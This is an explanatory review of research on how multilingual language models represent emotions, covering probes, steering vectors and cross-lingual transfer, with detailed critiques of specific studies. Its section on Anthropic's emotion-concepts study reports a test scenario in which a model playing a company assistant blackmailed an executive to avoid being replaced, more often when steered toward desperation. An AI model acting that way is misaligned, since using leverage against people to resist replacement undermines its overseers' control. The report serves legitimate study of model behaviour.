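# Shared and Language-Specific Emotion Representations in Multilingual Language Models

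## What a shared emotion representation would be, and how it is tested

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages to predict what comes next. Its internal activity on a sad sentence, such as "my dog died this morning", differs in a regular way from its activity on a cheerful one. Researchers can often identify the emotion from that activity alone, in Spanish or Hindi as well as in English. This doesn't show whether the same pattern marks sadness in Hindi and English. The model may have learned a single code for sadness shared across languages, an English code into which it converts other languages, or a separate code for each language.

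In this literature, an emotion representation is information in a model about the emotion that a text expresses or calls for. Its presence does not imply that the model feels anything. Most labelled emotion data is in English, so people tend to build emotion detectors and controls for English first. These transfer to another language only as far as its emotion representations overlap with the English ones.

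### Hidden states, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often around thirty. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, which is typically a thousand to several thousand numbers long. To get one hidden state for a whole text, researchers average the hidden states of its tokens or use the last token's. Each text is then a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

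The information in a hidden state changes with depth, so any claim about how a model represents emotion applies to particular layers. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained classifiers to sort English Reddit comments into six emotions and a neutral class, at five depths of two models. At the input, before any layer had combined the words, accuracy was at the chance level of about 14%. A quarter of the way through the layers, it was 64% in Qwen3-4B and 74% in Llama 3.2-3B. Halfway through, it was 72% and 78%.

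An emotion direction is a direction in this space along which texts expressing one emotion differ from other texts. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. Write m(e) for the mean hidden state, at a chosen layer, of texts that express emotion e, and K for the number of emotions. The direction for e is

v(e) = m(e) − (sum of m(k) over all other emotions k) / (K − 1)

The subtraction removes whatever all the texts have in common, such as being in English or coming from Reddit, but not features that happen to occur with the emotion. If the sad texts mention funerals more often than the others, the sadness direction will partly represent funerals.

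Several emotion directions together span an emotion subspace, which has far fewer dimensions than the full space. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed eight directions with the formula above. These always sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) instead collected hidden states for neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions, and kept the 50 directions along which these states varied most.

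Psychologists often describe emotions by two quantities, valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how activated or calm). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. Khan and colleagues built a valence direction by averaging the directions for joy, love, excitement and gratitude, then subtracting the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes hidden states as its input. The researcher freezes the language model, runs labelled texts through it, stores the hidden states from one layer and fits the classifier to them. For a choice between positive and negative, a common form is

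score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights and b a constant. A score above zero means "positive". Fitting adjusts w and b until the scores agree with the labels as well as possible, and accuracy on texts held back from the fitting measures how much the hidden state reveals. The weights w also define a direction, though seldom exactly the difference in means, since the fit exploits anything that separates the training labels.

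Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, giving h + αv, at one or more layers while the model runs. A positive α should push the output towards the emotion and a negative α away from it. A large enough addition in any direction will disturb the output. Khan and colleagues kept their additions to between 1% and 5% of the length of the hidden state.

### The Anthropic study of 171 emotion concepts

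Much of the recent interest in emotion vectors goes back to Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues' *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The researchers took 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels the emotion, without naming it. They averaged the model's hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions, which gives a vector with the same direction as the formula above but slightly shorter. They then removed the components along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary most. The main axis of variation among the resulting vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and the next with arousal ratings at 0.66. Steering with the vectors changed the model's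 behavior. In one test scenario, an earlier snapshot of the model played a company's AI assistant and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with a small addition of the "desperate" vector, and in none with the same amount of "calm". The emotion words, stories and prompts were all in English, and the main text describes no test in another language. The closest it comes is the incidental finding that a Chinese character for shaking or shock is among the five tokens that the "surprised" vector promotes most.

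Replications in open models have confirmed the valence axis more firmly than the arousal axis. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations with valence of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same share of variation on the main axis. The arousal correlation appeared only at late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. At least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to tokens that carry no concept, so a vector named after an emotion may contain other things.

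### Three hypotheses and their mixtures

Under the *language-neutral* hypothesis, a model has one direction for each emotion and uses it in every language. It encodes the text's language elsewhere in the hidden state. Directions extracted from Hindi and Swahili should then match each other as well as either matches English.

Under the *English-centred* hypothesis, or latent English, the middle layers represent other languages in a form built around English, because English dominates the training text. Hindi and Swahili would then resemble each other only through English, and emotion would be hardest to read in languages that the model converts poorly into this form. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version in which the middle layers work in one or more anchor languages, such as English and Chinese for the Chinese-made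 Qwen models. Researchers can look for such a stage with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state directly into output words.

If representations are *separate*, each language has its own emotion directions, and a probe trained on one language should do no better than chance on another.

Many experiments in this field train a probe on text in one language, such as English, and test it on another, such as Hindi. If the probe works on the second language, that counts against fully separate representations, but it fits the other two hypotheses equally well.

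A model's emotion representations can also be partly shared and partly language-specific. Suppose hidden states had only three dimensions, and the direction for joy was (1, 0.5, 0) in English and (1, 0, 0.5) in Hindi. Researchers compare directions using the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here the dot product is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 1 and each length is √1.25, so the cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The shared component is (1, 0, 0), to which English adds (0, 0.5, 0) and Hindi adds (0, 0, 0.5). A probe that takes the dot product with the English direction would give 1.25 for a joyful English text one step along that direction and 1 for a joyful Hindi text one step along the Hindi direction, so it would lose a fifth of the signal in Hindi. Steering with (1, 0, 0) would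 push text in both languages towards joy.

Different mixtures can produce the same cosine of 0.8. The same Hindi direction can also be written as 0.8 × (1, 0.5, 0), a weakened copy of the English one, plus a remainder of (0.2, −0.4, 0.5) that is perpendicular to English. This second description makes the example look English-centred, and only a third language can distinguish it from the first. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports valence axes with cosines of 0.47 between English and Spanish, 0.16 between English and French, and 0.46 between Spanish and French. If Spanish and French were each a weakened copy of English plus an unrelated remainder, their cosine would be about 0.47 × 0.16, or 0.08. The measured value is far higher, so on these figures Spanish and French share something that English lacks. However, the method uses only nine stories, and a direction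 estimated from so little text is noisy.

Cosines can also mislead because, in many models, a single component dominates nearly all hidden states. In the smaller of their two models, Khan and colleagues found a cosine of 0.076 between their valence direction and a sentiment direction learned from tweets. The cosine rose to 0.717 after they removed one dominant component of neutral text from the valence direction. A dominant component can also lower the measured overlap between two languages.

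The mix of shared and language-specific representations can also vary by layer. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studied representations of problem difficulty rather than emotion. Its probes transferred between languages best in shallow layers, but were more accurate within a single language in deeper layers. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026), summarizing other work, places shared processing in the middle layers and language-specific structure in the early and late layers. The two accounts disagree about where sharing peaks, possibly because they concern different properties, but under either one, a study of a single layer could find sharing or separation depending on the layer chosen. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) concludes that representations of different languages are partly entangled, and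 that an intervention in one language is more likely to carry over to related languages.

If emotion directions are arranged the same way in two languages, that does not prove that a multilingual model represents those emotions with a shared code. The direction for joy could lie near excitement and far from grief in both English and Hindi, even if the Hindi directions were in an entirely different part of the space. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had trained separately, each on one language, with no shared parameters, and found that a rotation could align their representations of parallel sentences. Their arrangements matched even though two such models cannot have a representation in common. To show a shared code, the directions themselves have to agree without a fitted rotation.

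### How a probe can fail although the direction is identical

A probe can also miss a shared representation. It has a threshold as well as a direction, and the threshold may not transfer to another language even when the direction does.

Suppose an English sentiment probe scores positive texts +1 and negative texts −1, with the threshold at 0. Another language uses the same direction, but all its hidden states sit 1.5 further along it because of a language difference unrelated to sentiment. Its positive texts score 2.5 and its negative texts 0.5. Both scores are above 0, so the probe calls every text positive and is right only half the time on a balanced test. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the representation is not shared. Subtracting the language's mean score, 1.5, brings the scores back to +1 and −1, and the probe then classifies every text correctly.

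Researchers have known of such offsets since at least the study of multilingual BERT, an earlier model. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) treated each sentence representation as the sum of a language-specific part and a language-neutral part, estimated the language-specific part as the mean over many sentences, and subtracted it. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem in current models. They trained probes to detect whether a question rests on a false premise. Even at the layer where transfer worked best, accuracy fell from 89% to 79% when they applied the English probe to Khmer. Across their eight languages, shifting the target language's representations so that their mean matched the source language's recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the gap was due to an offset. A linear map fitted on parallel questions recovered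 nearly all of it, but this result is harder to interpret because a flexible enough map can align representations that were never the same.

Subtracting the mean assumes that the mean contains information about the language and none about meaning, as *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020) states. With emotion data, this can easily be false. If nine in ten of the texts in the example above are positive, the mean score is 2.3, and subtracting it leaves the positive texts at 0.2 and the negative ones at −1.8. The positive texts are then barely above the threshold, and real texts, which scatter around their average, would often fall below it. To avoid this, the mean has to be computed from a balanced sample or from neutral text in the same language.

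The difference in means avoids this problem because it subtracts one set of hidden states from another in the same language, which cancels any offset common to both. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) observes this cancellation for pairs of concepts across 135 languages. Two languages can therefore have well-matched emotion directions and still show poor probe transfer.

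### Why decodable information need not be used

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about emotion, but the model may not use that information. Emotional texts use different words from neutral texts, so most layers will contain some trace of emotion whether or not later layers respond to it, and a probe can learn to find that trace from its training labels. Probe results are therefore correlational. Causal evidence requires changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output.

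Khan and colleagues tested both decoding and reliance on English text, using two small Qwen2.5 models. A probe given only the scores on eight emotion directions told positive from negative tweets with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other. Deleting the whole emotion subspace from the hidden states cut the models' own accuracy at the task by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, compared with less than one point for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion subspace also holds much more of the activity, so deleting it disturbs the hidden states more. When the researchers scaled the deletion down to match the size of the random one, the extra loss shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. On sentences from film reviews, it was about 0.6 points and not statistically reliable. The matched test removes only part of the emotion component, so it probably understates how much the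 models depend on it. Even so, a loss of one or two points is small given that the probe was about 90% accurate.

Steering shows that a model's output responds to a direction, but the model may hardly use that direction in ordinary operation. Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions of equal size. In the same study, the valence direction as first extracted moved the models' sentiment judgments less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After the researchers removed the dominant component of neutral text, the valence direction moved those judgments more than any of the 50 did.

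Probing and steering can give different results across languages. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested directions for grammatical correctness in seventeen languages. Probes transferred less well between more distant languages. Steering one language with another's direction strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences more than random directions did in 223 of 272 language pairs, but this effect did not reliably weaken with distance. An apparent decline had a p-value of 0.0006 when Rahbar treated the 272 pairs as independent observations, but 0.155 when the unit of analysis was the seventeen languages.

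In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probe did no better than chance on the language it was trained on, so its results cannot show whether anything transfers from those languages to others. Those four were also among the five languages most distant from the rest of the sample, which made the effects of distance and probe failure nearly impossible to separate. The same problem applies to emotion probes, so a cross-lingual emotion study should report accuracy within each language as well as between languages.

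A stricter causal test is to transplant a hidden state. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) takes hidden states from a prompt to translate one word and inserts them into a prompt for a different word in another language. If the model then produces the first concept in the second prompt's language, the transplanted state must have held the concept in a form the model can use in both languages. The equivalent for emotion is an English joy vector that makes Hindi output more joyful without changing its language.

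Transplants of English states into other languages are harder to interpret. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly in another language and replaced its middle-layer states with those from the English version. On average, this made the model favour the correct answer over its original wrong one. An English-centred model would behave this way, but so would a language-neutral model that processes English questions more accurately. Transplants from a third language would help distinguish between these explanations.

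### Why translated test sets can exaggerate sharing

Many cross-lingual experiments compare texts with their translations. This is useful because it holds content constant, but a probe may then transfer because of the shared content rather than the emotion. If an English sadness probe has partly learned to respond to funerals, it will transfer well to a Hindi translation of the same test set, because the translated texts mention the same funerals. It could do much worse on sad texts written by Hindi speakers about other things.

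Translated text also keeps traces of its source, such as English phrasing and English ways of expressing emotion. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on translated data adapt to these traces instead of learning properly cross-lingual representations, and that they score higher on benchmarks with the same traces. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) describes a related case in which translating the two halves of a test item separately reduced their overlap in wording, which models could use as a shortcut.

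A translated test set also usually keeps the emotion labels of the original. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (2023) objects that this assumes people in different cultures experience emotion identically. Studies disagree on how much this matters in practice. *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark of emotion across cultures, reviews studies in which emotion categories survived translation from English into Finnish, French, German, Hindi and Italian, and another in which roughly half of machine translations into Chinese failed to preserve the original emotion. When the emotion is lost, the label is wrong and transfer looks worse than it is, so translated test sets can understate sharing as well as overstate it.

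Texts written and labelled by native speakers avoid these problems, but they can differ in more than language. The datasets that Reichman and colleagues used include English Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. If a probe trained on one of these datasets is less accurate on another, the cause may be the language, the genre or the period.

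## Emotion directions from one language tested on others

Two studies have compared emotion directions from one language with text in others, with different methods and results. Reichman and colleagues built an emotion subspace from English sentences, compared it with human-written text in six languages, and concluded that the subspace is "universal". *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, a paper mainly about brain recordings, compares a single valence direction between languages in a short supplement. The directions agree only partly, and in one model the method stops working on input translated from English.

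### An emotion subspace from English rewrites

The synthetic corpus of neutral sentences and their emotional rewrites is evidently in English, since Reichman and colleagues score it with readability formulas designed for English but give no such scores for their Spanish, German, Italian and French data.

They ran each text through a model and averaged the hidden states of its tokens, separately at each layer. They then subtracted the mean over the whole corpus and applied singular value decomposition. If row i of a matrix X is the hidden state of text i minus the corpus mean μ, the decomposition writes

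X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. The researchers kept the first 50 (hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions). A new text with hidden state h then has 50 coordinates, Vᵀ(h − μ).

This procedure doesn't use the emotion labels. It assumes emotion is the main systematic difference between the texts, so that the leading directions capture it. But the study has nine categories (sad, happy, fear, anger, disgust, envy, excitement, surprise and neutral), and their means span at most eight dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted. At least 42 of the 50 directions must therefore capture something other than differences between the category means, such as topic or sentence length.

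The leading directions appear to represent emotion. The first resembles valence, with happy, surprise and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. The emotions also keep nearly the same order along it from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers checked this ordering only on the synthetic corpus and on GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit comments, so the result doesn't show whether it holds in other languages.

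Reichman and colleagues used eight datasets for the comparison with human writing. Three are in English: GoEmotions, the CARER tweets and the SemEval news headlines. EmoEvent contains tweets in both English and Spanish. The other four are German plays, Hindi short stories, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, and French news and encyclopedia texts for children. The datasets cover six languages, but in their ICLR 2026 conference abstract they count five, which is the number without English. The models were the base and instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests) versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, and the instruction-tuned Ministral 8B.

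### Cosines between emotion averages

For each emotion, Reichman and colleagues compared the centroid (the mean hidden state) of the human-written texts with that of the synthetic texts. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity was 0.84 in base Llama, 0.86 in base OLMo 2, 0.90 in OLMo 2 Instruct, 0.92 in Ministral and 0.93 in Llama Instruct. They take this to mean that emotions lie in similar directions across domains and languages.

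A centroid, unlike an emotion direction, still contains whatever all the texts have in common, which can inflate the cosine between two centroids. Suppose every centroid is the sum of a common component of length 3 and a perpendicular emotion component of length 1. If the emotion components of two centroids are also perpendicular to each other, the centroids share nothing about emotion, but their cosine is still 0.9, because their dot product is 9 and each has length √10.

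Centring each dataset on its own mean would remove the common component, but the paper describes centring only for the synthetic corpus. If the researchers subtracted the English synthetic mean from Hindi hidden states, the differences between Hindi and English text would have remained in those states.

The reported averages compare only matching emotions across languages, so they don't show whether the similarity is specific to each emotion. A cosine of 0.9 between Hindi sadness and English sadness would be strong evidence of a shared sadness direction if the cosine between Hindi sadness and English happiness were 0.2, but very weak evidence if it were 0.88.

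The researchers also fitted a linear regression to map the synthetic emotion space onto the space of each human-written dataset. In 50 dimensions, such a map has 2,500 adjustable numbers. If it had only nine pairs of centroids to match, it could map the synthetic centroids exactly onto the human ones in almost any arrangement. Even if Hindi sadness lay where English happiness lies, the map could still match sadness to sadness. The regression errors in the paper are not zero, so the actual fit was more constrained than this. A small error is still weak evidence of a shared code, since such maps can also align models that share no parameters. Refitting the map with shuffled emotion labels would show how much of the agreement comes from its flexibility, but the paper does not include this control. The researchers also don't report whether they computed the cosines before or after the fit. Cosines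 computed after it would not be evidence that the original directions coincide.

### Stress and distortion

Stress and distortion measure whether the distances between points are the same in two spaces. Let d(i,j) be the distance between points i and j in one space and d′(i,j) the distance between the corresponding points in the other. The classic measure, Stress-1, is

√( sum of (d(i,j) − d′(i,j))² / sum of d(i,j)² )

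The measure is 0 when all distances match. Its average over datasets was 0.38 in base Llama, 0.45 in Ministral, 0.46 in Llama Instruct, 0.56 in OLMo 2 Instruct and 0.67 in base OLMo 2. By a convention from the 1960s, values below 0.2 are acceptable. Reichman and colleagues point out that this convention was meant for maps with few dimensions, often two, and should not be applied to hidden states. Their objection is reasonable, but it leaves no threshold for judging these values.

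Both distortion measures use the distance ratios d′(i,j)/d(i,j). Average distortion is the mean of these ratios, and σ-distortion is their variance after each is divided by that mean. An average near 1 is weak evidence that distances are preserved, since some could double while others halve, so σ-distortion is more informative. In base Llama it is between 0.12 and 0.18 for most datasets, which means the standard deviation of the ratios is about 35% to 42% of their mean. The arrangement of the emotions is therefore recognizable from one dataset to the next but only loosely preserved.

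For comparison, the researchers measured how well GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, fits the synthetic emotion subspace in Llama Instruct. Its average distortion was 29, far worse than the values close to 1 or below that they report for emotional text in that model. By Stress-1, however, emotional text fits hardly better than the math problems do. GSM8K scored 0.52, while the emotion datasets averaged 0.46 in the full hidden state and 0.55 after projection into the 50 dimensions, and the English headlines scored 0.60.

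The distortion comparison is also not entirely fair, because the average for emotional texts excludes datasets where distortion became extremely high. For those datasets, the researchers reported the percentage of layers affected instead. In Llama Instruct, this happened for four of the nine sets of texts (counting EmoEvent's two languages separately), including the German plays and the English Reddit comments, each with 71% of layers affected. The figure of 29 for math problems is therefore compared only with the emotional datasets that had less extreme distortion.

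OLMo 2 Instruct did worst. All nine datasets were heavily distorted in some of its layers, from 34% of layers for French to 78% for Hindi, with an average of 49%. Reichman and colleagues call the resulting spaces "essentially mutually unintelligible" and suggest that this model encodes emotion differently for each dataset and language. However, the differences in distortion do not seem to be due to language. Distortion affected 63% of layers for English Reddit comments, more than for Italian or French. In Ministral, it affected 75% of layers for Hindi and 70% for the English CARER tweets.

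### Probe accuracy and the chance level

The researchers also trained linear probes to name the emotion of the human-written texts. Averaged over datasets, accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.46 with the full hidden state and between 0.34 and 0.39 with the 50 coordinates. The results for each dataset with the full hidden state vary much more:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 Instruct | Ministral |
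|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions (English) | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| CARER (English) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| SemEval (English) | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| EmoEvent (English) | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EmoEvent (Spanish) | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Short stories (Hindi) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Plays (German) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
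| Comments (Italian) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Children's texts (French) | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Reichman and colleagues describe these accuracies as above chance without giving a chance level. Guessing evenly among nine emotions would be right 11% of the time. A tougher baseline is the share of the most common label, which a probe can match by always predicting that label. This baseline could be high for Hindi, because three of the models labeled 40% to 52% of the Hindi sentences "neutral" when prompted to classify them. If the true share is similar, a probe that always predicted "neutral" would be about as accurate as the real ones.

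On the EmoEvent tweets, the probe scores exactly one in nine in four of the five models, in both English and Spanish, with almost no variation between layers. In base Llama, it is right about half the time on the same tweets. The four models don't have this problem on the English CARER tweets. An error in how the labels were matched would explain the low scores better than any property of the models. The EmoEvent scores lower the four models' averages, which are between 0.51 and 0.56 without them.

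In those four models, the French and Italian probes do about as well as the English ones or better. This suggests that emotion is readable even where text does not resemble the English training data, although accuracies on datasets with different label sets are not strictly comparable. The German plays give the lowest scores in most models, though their age and genre may be the reason.

The strength of this evidence for shared emotion representations depends on which texts the probes were trained on. The paper describes them as "trained on activations projected into the synthetic emotional latent space", which could refer to two procedures. The researchers may have trained one probe on the English synthetic texts and applied it unchanged to Hindi, in which case success would show cross-lingual transfer. Or they may have trained a new probe on each human-written dataset, using the English-derived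 subspace only for coordinates. A Hindi probe could then use entirely different directions within the subspace from an English one. Its success would show only that the subspace retains information about emotion in Hindi, which is a much weaker result because 50 high-variance directions will retain some information about most things.

The results for OLMo 2 Instruct suggest that the probes were refitted for each dataset. The model has the highest average probe accuracy of the five, even though its emotion spaces differ most from one dataset to another. These differences should have lowered the accuracy of a single probe reused unchanged, since a shift in the mean alone can be enough to make a probe fail, but they would not affect a refitted probe.

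### Differences between datasets and between languages

EmoEvent comes closest to isolating the effect of language because its English and Spanish tweets come from one corpus. In base Llama, where the probe works, accuracy was 0.55 for English and 0.50 for Spanish, Stress-1 was 0.36 and 0.38, and σ-distortion was 0.14 and 0.16. Switching from English to Spanish made less difference than switching from one English dataset to another, where accuracy ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. This is probably the study's best evidence for shared emotion representations, but it covers only one pair of closely related European languages, both with plenty of training text.

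Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, report that vectors for an emotion extracted from one dataset can replace those from another with minimal effect on performance, and that the common representation lies in the later layers. Swapping vectors is a stricter test than fitting a map because the vectors are used unchanged. A cross-language version would apply vectors extracted from Hindi stories to English ones. A swap between two English datasets would show how much performance is lost even when the language stays the same.

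### Steering the emotion a model names

The last experiment by Reichman and colleagues changes which emotion a model perceives in a text. At selected layers, a small neural network g takes the first 40 coordinates of the hidden state in the emotion subspace and computes a shift, which the researchers add to the hidden state:

h + V g(Vᵀh)

where V now holds 40 directions. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this shift depends on the text. The researchers trained a separate network for each target emotion with two aims. One was to make the word for the target emotion much more probable than other emotion words when the model has to name the emotion. The other was to keep the final hidden state close to the original, so that the text's meaning would survive.

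The method's success rate was how often the target emotion became the model's first choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average rate across emotions and datasets rose from 9% to 83% on English text and from 8% to 84% on text in other languages. In OLMo 2, it rose from 11% to 91% on English and from 11% to 86% on other languages. In Ministral, it rose from 10% to about 93% on English and from 11% to just under 80% on other languages.

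The starting figures show how often the model's first choice was the target emotion before steering, not how accurately it recognized emotions. The researchers steered the same texts towards each of the nine emotions in turn, and a model can give only one first choice per text. The nine starting rates therefore add up to at most 100%, and their average cannot exceed about 11%, however well the model recognizes emotions.

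The rates after steering show that the module can make a model classify nearly any text in six languages as sad or envious. The experiment covers only classification and does not test whether steering would make the model write sadder text in Hindi.

The module could succeed in six languages without a shared emotion representation. The researchers trained it to make the model rank one particular answer highest, and it could do that by pushing towards the answer word itself after the model has largely finished processing the Hindi sentence. They tested many variations of the method, but not a module working in 40 random directions, which would have shown whether the emotion subspace contributes anything special. They also do not state which texts or languages they trained the module on. If they used only English, the module transferred to five other languages, but if they trained it on each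 dataset separately, the experiment involves no cross-lingual transfer.

### The Hindi steering results

The averages for non-English text hide a large gap between Hindi and the other languages. The appendix gives the percentage of Hindi texts for which the target emotion was the first choice, before and after steering:

| Target emotion | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 9 → 100 | 14 → 30 | 32 → 53 |
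| Happy | 0 → 51 | 14 → 10 | 0 → 28 |
| Fear | 2 → 33 | 1 → 55 | 0 → 35 |
| Anger | 0 → 59 | 22 → 87 | 25 → 98 |
| Neutral | 52 → 98 | 46 → 82 | 40 → 96 |
| Disgust | 0 → 83 | 0 → 43 | 0 → 94 |
| Envy | 0 → 99 | 0 → 52 | 0 → 71 |
| Excitement | 0 → 58 | 1 → 10 | 0 → 45 |
| Surprise | 0 → 20 | 1 → 50 | 0 → 77 |
| Average | 7 → 67 | 11 → 46 | 11 → 66 |

Hindi is clearly the hardest case in Ministral and OLMo 2, where every other set of texts averages at least 81% and 85% respectively. In Llama, Hindi reaches 67%, but so do the English Reddit comments, so a low score in that model may not be due to language. Happiness, fear and excitement stay below 60% in all three models. The other emotions follow no common pattern. For example, steering towards sadness always works in Llama but fails more than two-thirds of the time in Ministral.

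Reichman and colleagues suggest that sparse vocabulary and unbalanced data limit steering in languages with less training text. Their follow-up experiments cast doubt on this, at least for fear in Hindi, one of the three cases they studied in detail. With the standard settings, steering raised the rate of fear from 2% to 33%. Doubling the margin by which the target word had to beat other emotion words during training raised it to 100%. The number of directions mattered just as much, but its effect was erratic: the rate was 81% with 20 directions, 6% with 25 and 65% with 30.

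Steering English tweets towards anger was similarly unstable, reaching 43% with the standard settings and 100% with the larger margin. So the weak Hindi result for fear is partly due to how the module was trained, and retraining with the larger margin might close much of the gap for other emotions too. Even a perfect score would not show whether the module uses a representation of fear that Hindi shares with English.

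### A valence axis from nine translated stories

The method in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* leaves much less room for fitting. The researchers wrote nine very short stories, one each for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, inspiration, joy, tenderness and a neutral state. In the story for joy, for example, an acceptance letter arrives from a program that the reader had forgotten applying to. A language model paraphrased each story 50 times. The researchers then averaged the last token's hidden state at the second-to-last layer over each story's paraphrases, which gave nine centroids. The valence axis is the direction along which the centroids vary most, with its sign chosen so that joy is positive.

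To test the axis, they projected sentences from SST-2, a collection of English film reviews, onto it. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. The English axis from Qwen3-4B reached 0.83, and random directions reached about 0.51. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is not affected by the shifted means that can cause errors in a probe with a fixed threshold.

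The researchers then machine-translated the nine stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and extracted a new axis from each translation. In Qwen3-4B, these axes did no better than chance on the English reviews. In mT0-base, a smaller model fine-tuned on many tasks in many languages, the axis from every translation did better than the English baseline.

The researchers read the failure of Qwen3-4B as a sign of English bias, but their method could also explain it. Their procedure takes the direction that varies most among nine points, which may not be valence. If translation makes some other difference between the stories slightly larger, the first component will track that difference instead, even if a good valence direction ranks second. The choice of layer could also be responsible. The second-to-last layer gave the best axis in English for most of the models, but it is close to the output,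 where a model chooses words in a particular language. A shared valence direction could exist in the middle layers and be gone by then. Even in English, the best layer can be elsewhere, as in Gemma 4, whose axis works best at layer 1.

The comparison with mT0 can't isolate the effect of language balance, because the two models also differ in size, design and training. It does show that valence axes from Japanese, Arabic and Russian can transfer to English without refitting or alignment in at least one model. This is cleaner evidence of shared representations than anything in the larger study, though it rests on nine stories and covers only the distinction between positive and negative emotion.

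The supplement also reports that arousal axes from different languages are almost perpendicular. This is uninformative because the same method fails to capture arousal even in English text, and there is no reason to expect axes that miss arousal to align. On one English word list, scores along the arousal axis correlated with human arousal ratings at no more than 0.18, compared with 0.70 for valence.

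### Chance and noise in cosines between directions

In the supplement, the cosine is 0.47 between the English and Spanish directions, 0.16 between English and French, and 0.46 between Spanish and French. These values look modest, but whether they are low depends on the cosines between unrelated directions and on how accurately the method estimates each direction.

The cosine between two random directions in D dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. The supplement does not name the model behind the three figures, but if it was mT0-base, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.036. Even 0.16 would then be more than four standard deviations above zero.

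This baseline is too easy to beat, because hidden states vary more in some dimensions than in others. If most of their variation lies in 50 dimensions, directions drawn from that variation will have cosines of about ±0.14 by chance, so 0.16 would be unremarkable. Directions for other concepts would make a more realistic baseline. The researchers built axes for twenty other concepts in English, such as urgency and sarcasm, and tested each one on stories written for the others. The average AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.97 when an axis was tested on its own concept. They chose the sign of each axis that gave the better result, which inflates both figures, but much of what an axis detects is clearly not specific to its concept.

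Noise works in the opposite direction and makes shared directions look less similar than they are. Treat each estimated axis as the true direction plus a random error perpendicular to it. If the cosine between an estimate and the true direction is a, two independent estimates in the same language will have a cosine of a² with each other. Estimates from two languages will have a cosine of a₁ × a₂ × c, where c is the true cosine between the languages. This gives

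c = observed cosine / √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeated estimates within each language. If two sets of nine stories in the same language gave axes that agreed at only 0.6, an observed 0.47 would imply a true cosine of 0.47/0.6, or about 0.78. The English–French figure would rise only to 0.27.

The value of r is unknown. In English, the researchers rephrased the stories, and scores along the old and new axes correlated above 0.93. If r were that high in every language, 0.47 would rise only to about 0.51. But the rephrased stories describe the same nine situations, and two axes can rank texts similarly without pointing in the same direction. To measure r properly, the researchers would need new stories about different events in each language.

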